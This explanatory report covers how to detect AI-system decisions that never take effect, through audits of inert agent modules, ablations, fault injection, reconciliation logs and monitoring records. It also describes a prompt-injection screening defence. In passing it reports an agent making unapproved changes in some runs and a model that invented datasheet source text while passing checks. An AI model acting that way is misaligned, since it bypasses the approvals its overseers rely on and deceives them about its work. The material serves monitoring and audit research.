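An overall average can reveal the fault if the effect is large. The number of graded cases needed to detect a drop is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting a drop from 99 to 89 percent takes about 85 cases per period, fewer than the retailer grades in a day. Large effects also drew attention to GPT-5's broken switcher and Facebook's ranking bug.

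Smaller effects are easier to detect when the metric covers only cases where the decision should matter. If the retailer grades only flagged requests, accuracy is 60 percent when the holds fail and close to 100 percent when they work, assuming reviewers make few mistakes. Without the holds, the chance that ten randomly chosen flagged requests were all handled correctly is less than 1 percent, so grading ten of them is more useful here than a week of random grading. The retailer also doesn't need an earlier period for comparison, because the expected accuracy comes from the safeguard's design. A figure of 60 percent is alarming even if it has been 60 percent since launch. A more direct measure is the share of flagged requests that the system actually held, which requires matching flags to holds in the log.

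The choice of denominator matters just as much in *Route Before Response*. Its baseline dispatched 76 percent of the main cases that it should have stopped. In a service where only one request in a hundred should be stopped, the same failure would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Scoring by pairs is even stricter, because a system that ignores the deciding fact cannot get both requests in a pair right. The baseline got both right in 10 percent of pairs.

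Metrics on the connections between components can also give an earlier warning than accuracy. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) examined an agent whose tools returned a growing share of incomplete responses over four stages. That share passed the 20 percent alarm threshold at the second stage, when accuracy was still 0.86. Accuracy, which a separate team measured, fell by only 0.03 over the four stages. As in the study by Sehgal and colleagues, the system was losing information rather than decisions.

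Each restricted metric covers only the decision somebody thought to measure. To catch the failure, the retailer has to know that the flags should stop payments, and the sample has to include flagged requests that went through without a review. The proposition also applies to restricted metrics. For example, if the system holds every flagged refund but releases them all before a reviewer has looked, the share of flags that led to a hold is still 100 percent.

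## How can an audit show whether a component changes anything?

An audit checks each component separately to see whether it can affect what the system does. Auditors can read the code, deliberately change a component's output (an intervention test), or remove the component (an ablation). Each method can give misleading results, and so can the alarms meant to detect unapplied decisions in daily use.

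### An audit of 25 named modules

*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 audit of an unnamed agent system. The system's documentation lists 25 modules around a language model and presents them as capabilities of the agent. The modules are named after ideas from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "global workspace".

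Four language-model agents, which could read the repository but not change it, answered four questions about each module:

1. What does the module compute, and on which lines of code?
2. Is that a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic under a grander name, a stub, or a name with nothing behind it?
3. Does the computed value reach any output of the running system?
4. What side effects does the module have?

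For the third question, a value counted as reaching the output only if it influenced control flow (which steps the program runs) or the content the system returned. Writing the value to a log or a display string did not count unless that string could change behaviour. The retailer's risk checker would fail this test because its flags reach only a log.

| What happens to the module's value | Modules |
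|---|---|
| It never reaches any production output | 18 |
| It appears only as decorative text or unused metadata | 4 |
| The module computes it properly and then discards it | 1 |
| The module calls a language model but never reads seven results it computed beforehand | 1 |
| The module reports actions as successful without carrying them out | 1 |

Chen and colleagues class the last seven modules as partial. None of the 25 influenced control flow.

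Many of these 25 modules made no real decision that could be lost. The self-awareness module picks its level of uncertainty at random, and the "holographic memory" turns each text into random numbers, so connecting them to the output would have passed on noise. The auditors found a genuine algorithm cut off from the output in about four modules: a planner, a controller, and two that adjust the agent's internal settings and divide its attention. Some of the causes were ordinary coding mistakes, such as an ignored return value and a mismatched key.

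### Connected, called and still without effect

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns that they did not find in existing catalogues of dead or badly designed code.

A module can be connected but never called. The "thalamic filter", which should route incoming signals, has links to four other modules but calls none of them. In the team's tests, signals marked as emergencies never triggered the special check they should have. A payment component with this fault would have a working link to the risk checker but never call it.

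A module can also be called and still do nothing. The module that coordinates the agent's two "hemispheres" has a broadcast function whose body is just "pass", Python's instruction to do nothing. Another of its functions is meant to adjust the balance between the hemispheres, but it returned 0.5 for all five settings the team tried. In the refund system, the payment component might call a function named "apply_hold" whose body nobody had written.

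In the remaining pattern, the component runs, but its output doesn't depend on the content it receives. The "global workspace" should compare what the other modules produce and broadcast the most important item. Instead, it takes its importance values from a fixed table, so 200 different sets of content all received the same score of 0.3867. A refund checker built this way would run on every request and return the same verdict each time, so its failure would be a wrong decision rather than an unapplied one.

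Profiling records which code runs, so it cannot reveal an inert or content-blind module, whose code does run. Chen and colleagues say profiling cannot reveal any of the three patterns, but a profiler that counts calls would show zero calls to the four modules behind the thalamic filter.

### Changing a module's values on purpose

Reading code can mislead, so the team also ran intervention tests on 11 of the modules and on one module of a second system. Before collecting the data, they wrote down 61 criteria with numerical thresholds. The results confirmed 53, contradicted five, partly settled two, and were ambiguous for the last because of its wording.

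The clearest test involved the "nine-state controller", a module that classifies its input into one of nine states and should then transform the input accordingly. The classifier was 100 percent accurate on its test task, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The module also computed transitions and gates to control the transformation. Altering those values left the output identical to the last bit, which is much stronger evidence that they had no effect than an unchanged accuracy score would be.

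One part of the state calculation did reach the output, but the module applied the state of the first example in each batch to all the others. When the researchers replaced that state with a random one, the error was the same to four decimal places, so the path from the classifier to the output carried no useful information.

The 53 confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, most of the faults are visible in the code, so many of the predictions restated what the auditors had already read. The tests still checked that reading, and no module that looked disconnected in the code turned out to have an effect. The auditors judged the other 14 modules only by reading the code.

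### Two repairs and a test that never ran

An audit that condemns nearly everything might simply be too harsh. To check this, the team repaired two modules whose algorithms looked sound.

The planner failed an example from its own documentation. It had to reduce a quantity called complexity from 12 to 5 but stopped at 7, because the code compared accumulated cost with a limit on the number of steps. The team had predicted that fixing four such defects would be enough. Those fixes raised the success rate on 36 test tasks from 0.028 (one task) to 0.639, which was too low to support the prediction. The rate reached 1.000 after the team fixed a fifth defect.

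In the controller, the team connected the discarded gates to the output. Multiplying by the gates cut the error by 52 percent, to almost the lowest level possible for that kind of mechanism. Adding them instead made the error slightly worse, so restoring a connection helps only if the receiving code uses the value correctly.

Each test measured one module by itself. The controller's task was a type of problem that its mechanism can represent, and its error figures come from single training runs. The team wrote the planner's tasks itself. The repairs show that both mechanisms can work, but not that the agent as a whole would improve.

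The second system, Aura, calculates a number called φ, which is meant to measure how integrated its parts are. A significance test compares φ with values calculated after shuffling the parts' histories against one another, which destroys any real dependence between them. Run by itself, the test correctly found no integration in random noise and strong integration in parts that influenced one another. But the live system never used it. The code that should have attached the test looked up each part's history in a dictionary that had entries for only two of the four possible subsystems. The selected subsystem was missing, so the function returned without attaching the test or raising an error. The system then fell back to accepting any φ above zero and classified noise as integrated.

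The test never ran, so it produced no verdict for the system to lose. This was a fail-open check, and repairing it requires one more dictionary entry and the computing time to run the test. Chen and colleagues ran Aura on a different kind of processor from the one it targets. That difference might have affected which subsystem was selected, but the entries are missing on any machine.

The audit's percentages can't be generalized to all agent systems, because the team chose systems that advertise grand mechanisms and didn't try to get a representative sample. Nobody measured how consistently the language-model auditors reach the same verdict, although each verdict cites line numbers that a person can check. The tracing also covered only code inside the repository, so a deployment script stored elsewhere could in principle call a module that looks unused. The procedure does carry over to other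 systems, and the team says it takes about an afternoon for 25 modules.

### Which faults can each method miss?

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Call tracing and profiling | That code runs | Results that no component uses, or that never vary |
| Program slicing | Which statements could affect a chosen value | Links through databases, other services or prompts, and dependences that never matter in practice |
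| Intervention test | That an output changes behaviour in the tested case | Effects that appear only in other cases, or only in some runs |
| Ablation | That results depend on a component being present | Why removing a component made no difference |

Program slicing starts from a chosen value and collects every statement that could affect it. If the retailer's engineers sliced backwards from the bank transfer, they would find the account and the amount but not the risk flag, so they could identify the fault without running the system. The method works less well when data passes outside the program. If one service writes the flag to a database and another reads it, an ordinary slice of either program covers only that program's part of the flag's path. If the flag goes into a prompt, the slice can show only that the text could affect the model's answer.

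An intervention test covers the whole route from a component's output to the final action. The engineers could take a legitimate request, force the checker's output to "hold" and see whether the money still moves. If the payment stops, the payment component depends on the checker. If the payment goes through, they need to rule out that this particular request would be paid whatever the checker's output, perhaps because it is below a threshold for automatic payment.

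*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search filters that a commercial web service silently discards from filters that wouldn't have changed the results anyway. A filter is a decision by the agent that should change what the service returns. The probe calls the service without the filter, with a valid value, and with a plausible but nonstandard value. If the valid value gives the same results as no filter, the filter makes no difference to that query and the probe excludes that case. If the valid value changes the results but the nonstandard one gives the same results as no filter, the service has silently discarded the nonstandard value.

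One search for vice-presidents returned 28,417 people when the company size was written as "51,200". With "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. All the calls reported success. The probe also repeats the unfiltered call to measure how much the results drift, since one query returned 3,216,043 records and then 3,216,042.

Across 27 vendors, services rejected the bad value with an explicit error in all 111 cases where their machine-readable description contained the rule. Where only the prose documentation gave the rule, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. In these cases, the service discarded the filter, returned nothing or reinterpreted the value. The test environment in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) similarly ignored unrecognised field names, so an agent received all 415 records and took them for a filtered list.

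A language model may act on a decision in one run and ignore it in the next, so a single intervention is not enough. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business-software tasks and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, a record showed that a change needed a review board's approval, and no approval existed. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change anyway in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run has an 84 percent chance of showing no violation, and a tester needs 18 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. No model in Khurdi's main test set caused damage on every run of any task.

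### Why removing a component may change nothing

Ablation seems to offer the most direct answer, because removing a component that matters should make results worse. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 160 modules in four agent systems, all using the same Qwen model. The modules were tools, blocks of instructions and supporting mechanisms in the software around the model. The team disabled one module at a time and ran the remaining system once on each of 30 to 50 tasks. They compared its score on each task with the median across all the versions that lacked one module, and tested whether removing that module made results significantly worse.

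In OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, only three of 27 modules passed this test. On a separate set of tasks, the full system succeeded in 29.4 percent of runs, while a version without the other 24 modules succeeded in 35.0 percent. In a customer-service agent for an airline, none of the 44 modules had a significant effect. With all 44 removed, the agent still had its basic tools and the airline's policy, and its success rate fell from 83.3 to 78.3 percent.

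Some of those modules may do nothing, but the same null result can have other causes.

Removing a component can have little effect because another component does the same job. PaperQA2, which answers questions from scientific papers, has a tool for gathering evidence. It also has an automatic step that gathers evidence during answer writing if the agent has collected none. Success was 38 percent without the tool and 32 percent without the automatic step. Neither differed significantly from the reference, and most other single removals gave between 32 and 42 percent. Success fell to zero in a version that lacked both. That version also lacked 13 other modules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing these two, but the obvious explanation is that each had compensated for the other's absence. Success was higher, at 22 percent, when every module was removed and the model answered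 the question directly.

An audit may also find no effect because the chosen tasks gave the component nothing to do. OpenHands has instructions for using version control, which tracks changes to code. In one task, it had to count an author's missing books from a library's inventory. With those instructions, its file editor and its skill library removed, it took the same steps and reached the same answer with a third fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). This result is weak evidence about whether the instructions matter when OpenHands edits code.

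Noise can hide a real effect. In the airline test, each of the 30 tasks was worth 3.3 percentage points and ran only once per module. *The Little Scientist* (2026) quantifies this problem for a research agent. With ten runs per version, its tests had only a 26 to 40 percent chance of detecting the observed gaps between versions with and without particular components. Reliable detection would have taken 27 to 45 runs per version.

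Noise can also look like an effect. OpenHands' improvement from 29.4 to 35.0 percent is ten extra successes in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points, so the 5.6-point gain is weak evidence that the smaller system is better.

More runs reduce the noise, and removing a component together with its suspected substitutes can reveal redundancy. Forcing a component's output can also help show whether it is redundant or inert. Suppose the retailer removes its risk checker and losses stay the same. The payment component may never have read the flags, or the bank may block the same fraudulent transfers. To find out which, the engineers can force a "hold" on a legitimate refund, which the bank would let through. The refund will be stopped only if the payment component reads the flag.

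### When an ablation does show an effect

If ablating a component changes a system's output, that doesn't prove the system had been applying the component's decisions. In Chen and colleagues' audit, the holographic memory resets the random-number generator that the whole program shares. Running the memory changed another component's random output from 0.3238 to 0.5356, although no component used the memory's own results. An ablation test could count that change as an effect of the memory.

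Components often come with extras, too. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, separate the rule $d$ that makes a decision from the response $r$ that follows it, including any information or tools the agent receives as a result. If $\mu(d,r)$ is the average result with that combination, replacing an old pair with a new one changes the result by

$$\mu(d_1,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_0)=\big[\mu(d_1,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_1)\big]+\big[\mu(d_0,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_0)\big].$$

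The first bracket is the effect of the better rule, and the second is the effect of the better response. If a system never applies its decisions, $\mu(d,r)$ is the same for every $d$, so the first bracket is zero however good the new rule is.

In an ordinary ablation, however, the old rule $d_0$ is to do nothing. A response that is never triggered has no effect, so the second bracket is zero and the new rule appears to produce the whole gain. Zhang and Chang discuss a monitor that warns an agent about faults and supplies information for recovering from them. The warnings and recovery information together helped. The monitor's designers then moved the same number of warnings to other points in the task, and completion differed by only 0.88 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4.39 to 6.14). The recovery information accounts for the gain they could detect, and the monitor's choice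 of when to warn made no detectable difference, which ablating the monitor would not have shown.

Zhang and Chang examined 33 comparisons in which agents did a task with and without a replaced component. Only 14 included the uncertainty of the difference.

The audit also has to count actions correctly. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* at first recorded messages as completed contacts even when a safeguard had refused to send them, which inverted the result of its ablation.

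### Finding every place that discards an error

Tests and alarms are components too, and their results can get lost like those of any other component. To look for such losses in the software that produced the study's own results, Khurdi read 22 files in full and classified every point where the code handles an error, retries, substitutes a default or times out. Of these 76 points, 41 made the problem visible or stopped the program, eight were trivial defaults, and 27 were silent.

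Eleven of the 27 were harmless. Among the others, one piece of code reran a failed task up to five times from a fresh start and kept only the last attempt, which would have hidden failures from a study of how often agents fail. Another gave the agent an empty result when a tool failed, so the error appeared in the logs but never reached the agent. Khurdi disabled the reruns and added guards elsewhere. One guard stops the program if a task's configuration misnames a server. Without it, the software would have dropped a check and might have turned a failure into a pass. Khurdi concluded that the results already collected were sound, but this was a self-assessment.

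A list of discarded errors does not include values that disappear without an error. The same software logged a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, but no code read that setting, and the models received a limit of 4,096.

### Planting faults to test a detector

Fault injection tests a detector by introducing faults for it to find. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) applies it to a service that extracts values from electronic component datasheets. During development, one model had passed the accuracy check without opening any datasheet. A setting that forced its replies into a fixed format had blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model supplied the values directly and invented the source text. Someone noticed the problem while reading a record of the tool calls.

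Ye and Lin then wrote two rules for answers that pass the accuracy check. One flags runs in which the model never called a tool for navigating the datasheet. The other flags runs in which it navigated but never used text search or table extraction to verify what it found. For each of 25 values, they made one run without the navigation tools and one without the verification tools, and set each run's answer to a correct one. The rules flagged all 50 faulty runs and none of the 207 normal ones.

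As Ye and Lin point out, the perfect detection rate follows from the design, because the planted faults removed exactly the tools that the rules check for. The absence of false alarms is real evidence, but the 207 runs repeat the same 25 values, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11 percent per value.

Another test used faults that the rules were not built to catch. In 100 runs, the models had all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or pages from the wrong datasheet. The models answered in eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. In six of these, the model had correctly read the wrong datasheet. Rules that check only whether the model called its tools cannot distinguish these runs from good ones. A detector for the refund system could have the same weakness. If engineers test it only by deleting flags, they won't learn whether it detects flags that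 arrive but have no effect.

### Breaking a system to prove that a check fires

A set of checks can miss the removal of a component even if it passes a correct program and fails a badly broken one, which is how engineers often validate it. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) wrote 11 checks for the part of a chat interface that rebuilds a conversation from incoming events. The correct version passed all 11, and a version with every kind of defect failed eight. But when they removed only the guard against duplicate events, all 11 checks still passed. A separate guard against out-of-order events was rejecting the duplicates, so the checks could not show whether the missing guard had ever worked. Redundancy can hide a component's value in an ablation in much the same way.

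Xu and Tao added a check for that case and froze the set. They then asked a reader who had not seen the test inputs to specify ten single faults. The checks caught five. Three escaped because no test input made the faulty code behave differently. The other two corrupted the program's internal state in ways that no check could detect. After the team added five inputs, the checks caught all ten faults. The second score doesn't predict how the checks would do on new faults, because the team designed the added inputs to catch the ones it had missed.

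Some checks cannot fail. In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), 49 assertions compared a generated table with a handwritten one. After someone deleted the handwritten table, the assertions compared the generator's output with itself and kept passing. The team replaced them with handwritten expected values. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) covers the wider problem of tests whose expected value changes with the fault.

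An auditor can find checks that don't test their rules by breaking each rule on purpose and seeing whether its check still passes. Wu required this for every new guard in the personal assistant, and it revealed the 67 checks that ran no code. It also revealed guards that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text. Khurdi tested the program that labels damage in a similar way. Each of the 20 tasks came with one script that had to trigger a damage label and another that failed the task harmlessly and must not trigger one.

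The retailer could do the same by cutting the connection between the checker and the payment component in a test copy of the system, then sending a refund request that the checker will flag. If no alarm sounds, the monitoring is inadequate. The engineers should also send that request before cutting the connection. If the refund goes through then, the connection was already broken.

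## What must a log record to show that a decision took effect?

An intervention test shows that a connection worked when somebody tested it. The connection may break the next day, so the retailer also needs a log that shows, for every flag, whether the refund was on hold. Many logs of AI decisions don't record this.

### From actions to decisions, and from decisions to actions

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and authorises each action before it runs. It issues a signed token for one exact action, and the tool should refuse any call that lacks a valid token. Fatmi measures how well this works as

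$$\text{coverage} = 1-\frac{\text{executions without a valid token}}{\text{all execution attempts}}.$$

In a test on one workstation, coverage was 0.9993 in normal operation. Fatmi attributes the shortfall from full coverage to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose.

Coverage checks that every action has a decision behind it, but not that every decision led to an action. Suppose the software approves 100 refunds and the payment component loses ten of the approvals. The other 90 payments all have valid tokens, so coverage is perfect while ten customers wait for their money. An order to send a request to a reviewer can be lost in the same way. Fatmi's sample record contains a fingerprint of the action, the policy version, a fingerprint of the system's state, the decision, a timestamp and a link to the previous record, but it has no field for what happened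 after the decision.

An authorisation check would catch the retailer's 250 unheld refunds only if it tested whether the decision permitted each payment. A check that only confirmed that each payment had a decision record would pass all 10,000 refunds, because the checker had evaluated every one.

A more detailed record of the decision doesn't show that it took effect either. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a "decision artifact" that records how a system turned a goal into a plan, including the policy versions, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. All six of the paper's audit questions could be answered from the artifact, compared with two from an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests. But the artifact covers only the path from goal to plan, so it would be just as complete if no component ever carried out the plan.

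### The minimum record

The reverse check starts from each decision and looks for the action it called for. This requires log entries from several components, all with the same decision identifier.

| Entry | Who writes it | Refund example | Link it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Risk checker | Decision 7041: hold request 88213; score 0.91, threshold 0.80 | Computed, recorded |
| Dispatch | Risk checker | 7041 sent at 10:02:07 | Sent |
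| Receipt | Payment component | 7041 received at 10:02:08 | Received |
| Action | Payment component | Request 88213 held under 7041 | Executed |
| Effect | Bank and review queue | No transfer for 88213; request waiting for a reviewer | Effect observed |

The checker creates the identifier and sends it with the flag, and the payment component copies it into its own log entries. The payment component can't copy an identifier it never received, so finding the identifier in those entries is good evidence for the fourth link. Without the identifier, an auditor has to match records by customer, amount and time, and could easily confuse two $40 refunds to the same customer. The request number alone is not enough, because the checker may evaluate the same request twice and reach different decisions.

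The action entry has to describe what the payment component did. If a programmer fills that field by copying the decision, the two will always match, even when money was sent against the decision. The code that performs the action should write the entry after the action is complete. The entry still depends on the payment component recording its own action correctly, and the CascadeLedger audit is limited by a similar dependence on the recorder. The effect entry therefore has to come from a separate source, such as the bank's statement.

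Five matching entries don't prove that the decision caused the action. A payment component that held every request would produce matching entries for all 250 flags, although the 9,750 holds without a flag would reveal the fault. Daily reconciliation shows whether actions agree with decisions, but an occasional intervention test is needed to show that the actions depend on the decisions.

### Reconciling 250 flags

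Reconciliation means matching the record of decisions against an independent record of actions and listing what does not match. For the refund system, one database query does most of the work:

```
SELECT d.decision_id, d.request_id, d.decided_at
FROM decisions AS d
WHERE d.output = 'hold'
  AND d.mode = 'live'
  AND d.decided_at < now() - INTERVAL '10 minutes'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
      SELECT 1 FROM review_queue AS q
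      WHERE q.decision_id = d.decision_id
        AND q.entered_at <= d.decided_at + INTERVAL '10 minutes')
  AND NOT EXISTS (
      SELECT 1 FROM cancellations AS c
      WHERE c.decision_id = d.decision_id
        AND c.cancelled_at <= d.decided_at + INTERVAL '10 minutes');
```

The query lists every flag more than ten minutes old that has no matching entry in the reviewers' queue and no cancellation. The condition on "mode" excludes flags from a shadow trial, which are not meant to take effect.

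The result is empty in a working system, but in the retailer's system it contains about nine rows after the first hour and all 250 by the end of the first day. Finding the same fault by grading random cases would have taken weeks.

The advantage is greater when the fault is partial. If the payment component loses one hold in 50, the query returns five rows a day. Accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points, because two of those five requests are bad refunds. By the earlier formula for graded samples, detecting that fall would take about 3.9 million graded cases per period, or more than 50 years at 200 a day.

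Comparing daily totals would be simpler but weaker. If one flag creates two queue entries and another creates none, both totals are 250.

Some rows will have innocent explanations, and the log needs enough detail to sort them out.

The time limit for a hold should depend on when the bank sends the money. If it sends payments in hourly batches, a hold placed after 12 minutes may still stop the refund, but if it sends them at once, a hold placed after one minute is too late. The team should list late holds separately rather than raise the limit until none are flagged, because growing delays may be the first sign of a failing connection. Sometimes the hold was on time and only its log entry arrived late. Running the query again the next morning removes those rows, since it compares when the events happened.

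**Cancelled flags.** A customer may withdraw a request, or an employee may lift a flag. The log must record each cancellation with the decision's identifier, the time and the name of whoever cancelled it. Cancellations also need a separate count, because if a faulty script cancelled all 250 flags, the query for unapplied decisions would return nothing.

If the checker resends a flag under the same identifier, the query result doesn't change, because the query only checks for at least one queue entry. If the resent flag gets a new identifier, the request has two flags but only one hold, which produces a false alarm. When the checker re-evaluates a request and changes "hold" to "pay", the record of the new decision should identify the one it replaces.

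The query also has two blind spots. If the checker stops writing to its log, there are no flags to match and the result is empty, so the team should compare the number of decisions with the number of requests the website received. And a request may enter the queue and leave it before a reviewer has looked. Adding the reviewers' rulings and the bank's records exposes this:

| Queue entry | Reviewer's approval | Bank transfer | Likely meaning |
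|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The flag was never applied |
| No | No | No | Something else stopped the payment, or it is still pending |
| Yes | No | Yes | The hold came too late or ended without a review |
| Yes | No | No | The hold is in force |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The hold worked and the reviewer approved the refund |

### Does a missing record count as a failure?

A row in the query's result means that a record is absent. Perhaps the hold never happened, or perhaps it did and the log lost the entry. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a record format designed to keep these possibilities apart. It has four kinds of signed record:

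- A Decision contains the verdict and the policy behind it.
- A Control tracks the instruction. The sender can record that it dispatched the instruction and the receiver that it arrived, and these count as different facts. A Control can also record a failed delivery.
- An Execution contains the acting component's own account, which is "executed", "failed" or "suppressed".
- An Effect contains an observation of the result and states whether the observer is independent of the component that acted.

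The Control contains a digest (a short fingerprint) of the authorised action, and the Execution contains a digest of the action the component carried out. If the two digests differ, the component did something other than what the decision authorised.

A program called the reconciler then compares the records. Each check ends as satisfied, failure, missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. An absent record always counts as "missing", never as success or failure. The overall result is a failure if any check failed, and "incomplete" if none failed but some remain unsettled. If the retailer's log contained only 250 Decisions, the result would be "incomplete". Abak reasons that the reconciler has only the records it was given, and that the lack of a receipt doesn't prove a message never arrived.

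A check that never ran can easily be recorded as passed. When an outside developer wrote an independent program to verify AIREP records, it matched the expected answers in 17 of 18 cases. In the other case, the expected answer listed a signature check as passed, but the check had never run because an earlier test had found that the key was revoked. The outside program reported "not evaluated", and AIREP's own evidence ledger records this as an error in the expected answer.

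AIREP can't fully record the refund fault, because an Effect must refer to an Execution that belongs to the same Decision. A payment component that never received the flag can't write that Execution, so the bank's evidence of a transfer can't be linked to the Decision. An auditor would have to compare the bank statement with the Decisions separately. A valid signature shows only who wrote a record, so a component can sign a false one. The format is experimental. Abak has tried it on eleven synthetic scenarios based on the open-source Hermes agent, including an approval that nobody dispatched and an instruction that nobody executed, but reports no use in a live system.

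Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, take a stricter view of missing records. In their example, an agent that sets up network connections with a guaranteed maximum delay reserves capacity in a neighbouring network, then changes its plan. If no record shows whether the neighbour released the old reservation, the operator can't safely finish or undo the work, whatever happened. Erman and colleagues call this an "assurance gap" rather than just a monitoring gap.

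One proposed design would give each service a profile of the records it must produce at every phase. For an executed action, the service must record the effect, a confirmation of the outcome and an identifier that stays the same across retries. An observer program reports any missing records. When storage runs short, the service may drop diagnostic detail but none of the mandatory records. A service that can't meet its profile should not get unrestricted autonomy. The design includes five hypotheses for future tests but has no experimental results yet.

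The two positions are compatible, because Abak addresses what an auditor may conclude and Erman and colleagues address what an operator should do. A missing hold doesn't prove that the money left, but it is a good reason to alert somebody and check the bank. It is stronger evidence when the log is more reliable. If the queue's log loses 0.1 percent of its entries at random, 250 flags a day will produce one false row every four days on average, so a single row is weak evidence. Random loss can't plausibly explain 250 rows in one day, so either the holds or the logging must have broken down, and the bank statement will show which.

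### Empty fields and adoption counts

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) puts each decision and the reports of whether it was applied in a single record. One component, the "reasoning plane", decides on each action. It sends directives to four groups of controls that companies already have, which cover the network, identities, data, and the devices or servers on which agents run. It also opens a record of the decision with four empty status fields, one for each group. Each group then returns a signed report of success, failure or partial success, which fills its field. If a directive gets lost, its field stays empty, and an auditor can find it without matching separate logs.

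Tallam also requires that auditors be able to tell a missing record from a record that nothing happened. In 1,000 simulated workflows, reconstructions from incomplete records never ruled out an action that had taken place. That test covered the core of the policy engine, not a live agent. Some controls may report only after the action has gone ahead, so an empty field needs a deadline, just as a missing hold does. The control that did the work also reports the status, so the status can't replace an outside observation of the effect.

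A status report is harder to obtain when the acting component is a language model that may read a message and carry on as before. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, deal with this by checking what the model did next. They added a separate, fast decision model to a biomedical research agent. It answers fixed questions at 13 points in a task, such as which stored instructions ("skills") might help or whether the answer needs another check, and influences the agent only through prewritten messages. For each decision point, the log yields three rates:

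- how often the question came up per task (the check "fired")
- how often the decision model then intervened (it "acted")
- how often the agent did what the message suggested (it "adopted" the action).

For the retailer, the corresponding counts would be 10,000 checks, 250 flags and no holds.

At the start of every task, the agent received a briefing that could suggest skills. It loaded a suggested skill after 38 percent of these briefings with a decision model called JEV, and after 7 percent with LAYA, a smaller model not trained for the job. It followed reminders about coding conventions and about staying inside its workspace 82 to 100 percent of the time. A log of only the decision model's output would not have shown the difference.

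Low adoption is not necessarily a fault here, because the briefings were advice. In a separate test on synthetic tasks, untrained LAYA chose a correct skill at most 4 percent of the time, so the agent may well have been right to ignore it. Adoption can also overstate a message's influence, since the agent loads skills without prompting. On 23 questions that the agent answered correctly only without JEV, it loaded the relevant skill in 13 runs with JEV and 16 without. To estimate influence better, one can compare adoption with what the agent does when it gets no messages. Hou and colleagues ran such a control, in which the system recorded every decision point but never intervened.

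### When the expected count is wrong

Reconciliation needs a reliable count of the records expected. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an early-stage agent that examines documents for a financial audit, and ran it 220 times on synthetic sets of ten documents. One monitor compared the number of documents declared at the start with the number that later stages processed. It raised a critical finding in every run, and the paper's discussion describes documents dropped between stages.

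A footnote gives a different explanation. The simulator also counted hidden files that macOS creates, so it declared 20 documents when there were only 10. The agent had processed all 10.

The agent did contain a lost decision, which the team knew about in advance. Its first stage identified each document's type but never passed the type on, so the next stage treated every document as an invoice. In a related defect, a stage that should have compared documents received none and reported "pass" every time.

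A different monitor detected the effects of the lost type, finding about 46 extracted values per run that the document did not support. The triage rules rated these findings as marginal and sent them all to automatic tracking, without human review. Of the 243 findings that went to people, 220 came from the miscounted files. The triage rules therefore gave a false alarm priority over the lost decision. Boston and colleagues still count the monitoring as a success because the pattern of findings pointed to the faulty stage.

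Comparing each decision with what was applied would have been more direct. For each document, the log could record the type that the first stage assigned and the template that the next stage used. A query for documents where the two don't match would return every purchase order and bank statement in the set. It would also show which decision was not applied, which a count of documents can't do.

The lost type also hid other problems. Each of 100 document sets contained one planted error, but the monitors produced the same pattern of findings for these sets as for the clean versions.

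### When the log omits scores and thresholds

An auditor can tell an unapplied decision from a changed rule only by knowing what the system decided and on what basis. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, learned this by auditing CASCADE, a system they had built. CASCADE screens text for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model will read. It allows each text, blocks it or refers it to a person. According to its documentation, it blocks any text that scores at least 0.49.

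In the audit of 5,000 texts, with an optional language-model reviewer switched off, the block rule stopped 24 of the first 48 texts and none afterwards. Among the later texts, 3,443 had a logged score of 0.49 or more, and CASCADE referred 3,291 of these to a person instead of blocking them. It looks like block decisions stopped taking effect.

The log doesn't show whether a decision took effect, because it contains neither the combined score the system decides on nor the threshold for that score. The score it does contain measures only a text's similarity to known examples. A calibration component sets the threshold, which varies between requests. The code showed that this component behaves differently during a warm-up period, which lasts 50 requests by default. That explains why the blocks stopped, but nobody can tell from the log what the block threshold was after the warm-up. The records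 also don't show which of the two behaviours the design intended.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recovered some of the missing information indirectly. The test set contained 1,120 groups of identical texts. In 13 groups, one text had a different outcome from the rest, and it was always among the first 48 texts, which confirmed that the system's behaviour had changed. The code contained four candidate values for the lower threshold, which triggers a referral. The system adjusts some scores to exactly 0.05 below this threshold and others to 0.02 below it. The log had 158 scores at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34, and both point to a threshold of 0.36. Storing the threshold with each decision would have made these inferences unnecessary.

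A log record should also show the input each component received. After the warm-up, all 27 blocks came from a guard meant to inspect a tool's responses for leaked passwords. The test had no such responses, so the system gave the guard the first 100 characters of the incoming text. The blocks took full effect, but 23 of them were wrong because they stopped harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

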